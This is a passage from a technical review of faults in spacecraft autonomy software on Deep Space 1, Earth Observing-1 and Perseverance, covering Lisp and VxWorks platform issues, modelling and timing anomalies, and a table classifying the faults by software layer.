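The figure of 100 to 200 is the least plausible overall total, since Smith and colleagues list 193 defects in the planner alone. It comes from a short summary by researchers who were not on the testing team, and may cover only some of the tests. The 580 reports are the best basis for comparing parts of the system because they are broken down by part. The table's figure of 233 for the planner also matches the count by Nayak and colleagues, who give 211 earlier reports and 22 late change requests.

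### Lisp, C and the operating system

The Remote Agent's platform faults came from interactions between Lisp and either the C flight software or its operating system, VxWorks, even when each program was correct on its own.

Some bugs arose because the two languages' compilers laid out data differently. Suppose a message contains a one-byte flag followed by a four-byte number. One compiler might put the number immediately after the flag, while the other leaves three empty bytes between them. A program expecting the first layout would read the three empty bytes and the first byte of the number as the whole number. The team found and fixed these mismatches early, using tests that passed many combinations of data between the languages.

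The team solved the later problem of missing VxWorks functions by following a detailed procedure each time it built the Remote Agent and the flight software. It had to deal separately with each function that did not behave as Lisp required.

The team removed the parts of Lisp used only for development, including its debugger, to fit the Remote Agent into 32 megabytes of memory. Removing them probably made these faults harder to investigate.

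The redesigned task switching replaced Lisp's frequent interrupts with a less frequent signal from the flight software's timing service. The deadlock depended on when Lisp suspended a task, so the change could have affected how often the deadlock occurred, but none of the accounts of the flight blames the new scheduler.

EO-1's planner, CASPER, also had difficulties with its platform, although it was written in C++ rather than Lisp. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how CASPER's developers reduced the program from 12 megabytes to 5. The flight software's old compiler duplicated large amounts of standard library code, so they wrote a smaller replacement for that code, which could be slower at finding stored items. The satellite also had no file system, so the team had to add one in memory.

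### Flight anomalies on Earth Observing-1

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) divides EO-1's anomalies into modelling, software, operator and hardware faults. Modelling faults were the most common. The paper describes four anomalies in detail, two of which involved overly strict rules in the model.

On 15 July 2004, EO-1 was due to send its stored images to Earth and then erase them. Its executive, SCL, used a model that required the radio's voltage and current to be at the right level before SCL could switch the radio on. But these readings were not valid until the radio was on, so SCL did not start the transmission. It also did not erase the images, because the model allowed erasure only after a successful transmission. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the team later removed the faulty rule.

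Ground tests had missed the error because the testbed had no radio and its simulator always supplied readings as if a radio were already on.

On 31 January 2005, operators switched the radio on themselves for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the radio to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact included a command to switch the radio on, which conflicted with the model because the radio was already recorded as on, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators switched the radio off when they had finished, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its start time was too close.

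Tran and colleagues attribute this anomaly to human intervention, but the model and the search contributed too. The model did not account for people using the radio independently, and CASPER resolved the conflict hours before it needed to. If it had waited, the conflict would have disappeared. The team removed the rule about changes of state because a search method that could delay such repairs was still experimental.

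The other two anomalies came from the software platform. On 1 April 2004, EO-1 photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copied part of the image into memory for analysis. A bug in how the flight software handled time caused SCL to record the copying as failed. CASPER had already sent SCL the first analysis and could not withdraw it, but SCL blocked it. CASPER then deleted a second analysis planned for an hour later. The copying had succeeded, so EO-1 could have carried out both analyses.

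On 26 February 2005, SCL commanded a camera's cover to close after the camera took a picture of Peru. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL did not register the change in time. SCL repeated the command, which did no harm. The cause of the heavy load was still unknown when Tran and colleagues wrote their paper.

In the July, April and February cases, the equipment was working or ready to work, but SCL lacked a valid reading or confirmation. Deep Space 1 had a similar problem when it lost the message about its engine. EO-1's layers of checks could stop a dangerous command, but one bad reading could also make them stop useful work. Tran and colleagues suggest comparing two readings where possible. For example, EO-1's Hyperion instrument had one reading for whether its cover was open or closed and another for how far it had opened.

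EO-1 also carried Livingstone 2, a newer version of the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, from autumn 2004. It was not running during any of the four anomalies. Its model covered the spacecraft but not CASPER or SCL, so it could not have diagnosed faults in those programs anyway.

Modelling faults were common partly because EO-1 had no realistic testbed. But the team had records from a satellite already in flight, so it could compare CASPER's commands with those people had sent earlier for the same observations. A difference in the order of the commands might reveal a missing constraint.

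Errors in the model were easier to correct than errors in the code. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that a model change required only sending a file and restarting the autonomy software. A major software release took three weeks to send and several days to check, and the team managed only four in about 18 months. Operators could nearly always work around a fault in the meantime, but this restricted what the satellite could do or gave them more work.

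### The faults by layer

The table lists the main faults from Deep Space 1, EO-1 and Perseverance. A fault with several causes appears under the layer that seems most important.

| Layer | Spacecraft | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Deep Space 1 | Probe and testbed had different asteroid files | More backtracking, but a valid plan |
| Model | EO-1 | Rule required valid radio readings before switch-on | Operators had to start the transmission |
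| Model | EO-1 | Rule did not allow for operators using the radio | Planner deleted a radio contact |
| Model | Perseverance | Errors in heating data | Some activities failed |
| Search | Deep Space 1 | Thrashing in ground tests | No plan within the time limit |
| Search | Perseverance | Planner did not schedule an activity | Activity lost |
| Executive | Deep Space 1 | Missing critical section | Deadlock ended the first run |
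| Platform | Deep Space 1 | Lisp did not fit the flight software and VxWorks | Extra work before flight |
| Platform | EO-1 | Bug in the flight software's time code | Image analysis did not run |
| Platform | EO-1 | Processor overloaded | Executive repeated a command |
| Interfaces | Deep Space 1 | Message about the engine lost | Planned thrusting did not happen |
| Interfaces | Perseverance | Unusual activation through a relay spacecraft | Rover rejected the plan |

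The number of rows does not show which layer was least reliable, because the spacecraft flew for different lengths of time, and some teams described faults more fully than others. Classifying the faults also involves some judgement. For example, Perseverance's missing activity was only partly caused by the planner's software, and Gaines does not say whether the error was in the search itself.

### Did the goals ever fail?

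None of the faults known to have stopped useful work in flight came from a wrongly stated goal. But the goal layer did fail at least once. The asteroid file on Deep Space 1, which was part of that layer, was not the version the team had rehearsed with. The mistake was harmless because the planner could still find a valid plan. With a less fortunate set of asteroids, the planner might have run out of time.

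Wrong goals also caused problems in ground testing. Smith and colleagues report that after changes to the model or interfaces, some planner tests ran with goals or starting states that the testers had not intended, so a test could wrongly pass or fail. The testers caught some of these errors in trial runs but found others only when they analysed the results, and then had to repeat the tests. Automatic checks on the goal files could have caught many of the errors earlier.

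Wrong goals are hard to count because neither classification of the Remote Agent's defects has a category for them. A wrong goal might be listed under "other" or "interface", or not listed. On EO-1, a scientist's mistaken request would probably have counted as an operator fault. A request that followed a false detection would be a faulty goal too, but nobody has published a count of these errors.

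Errors in the model caused failures even when the goals were correct, so checking only the goals would not have revealed those errors. On 15 July, EO-1's operators correctly requested its images, but a rule in the model prevented the transmission. The contact planned for 31 January was also correct, but CASPER deleted it.

The goals were also fairly easy to get right. The Remote Agent flew with only two goals in its mission profile, both written by its developers. A mission with dozens of competing goals, written by scientists who did not know the planner, would create many more chances for mistakes.

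EO-1 provides a longer record. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that the software became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004. It had taken more than 1,500 images by April 2005. But its developers chose which four anomalies to describe, so these examples cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Nearly all the other fault records also come from people who built or tested the systems. They understood the faults better than anyone, but they also decided what counted as a fault and which faults to publish.
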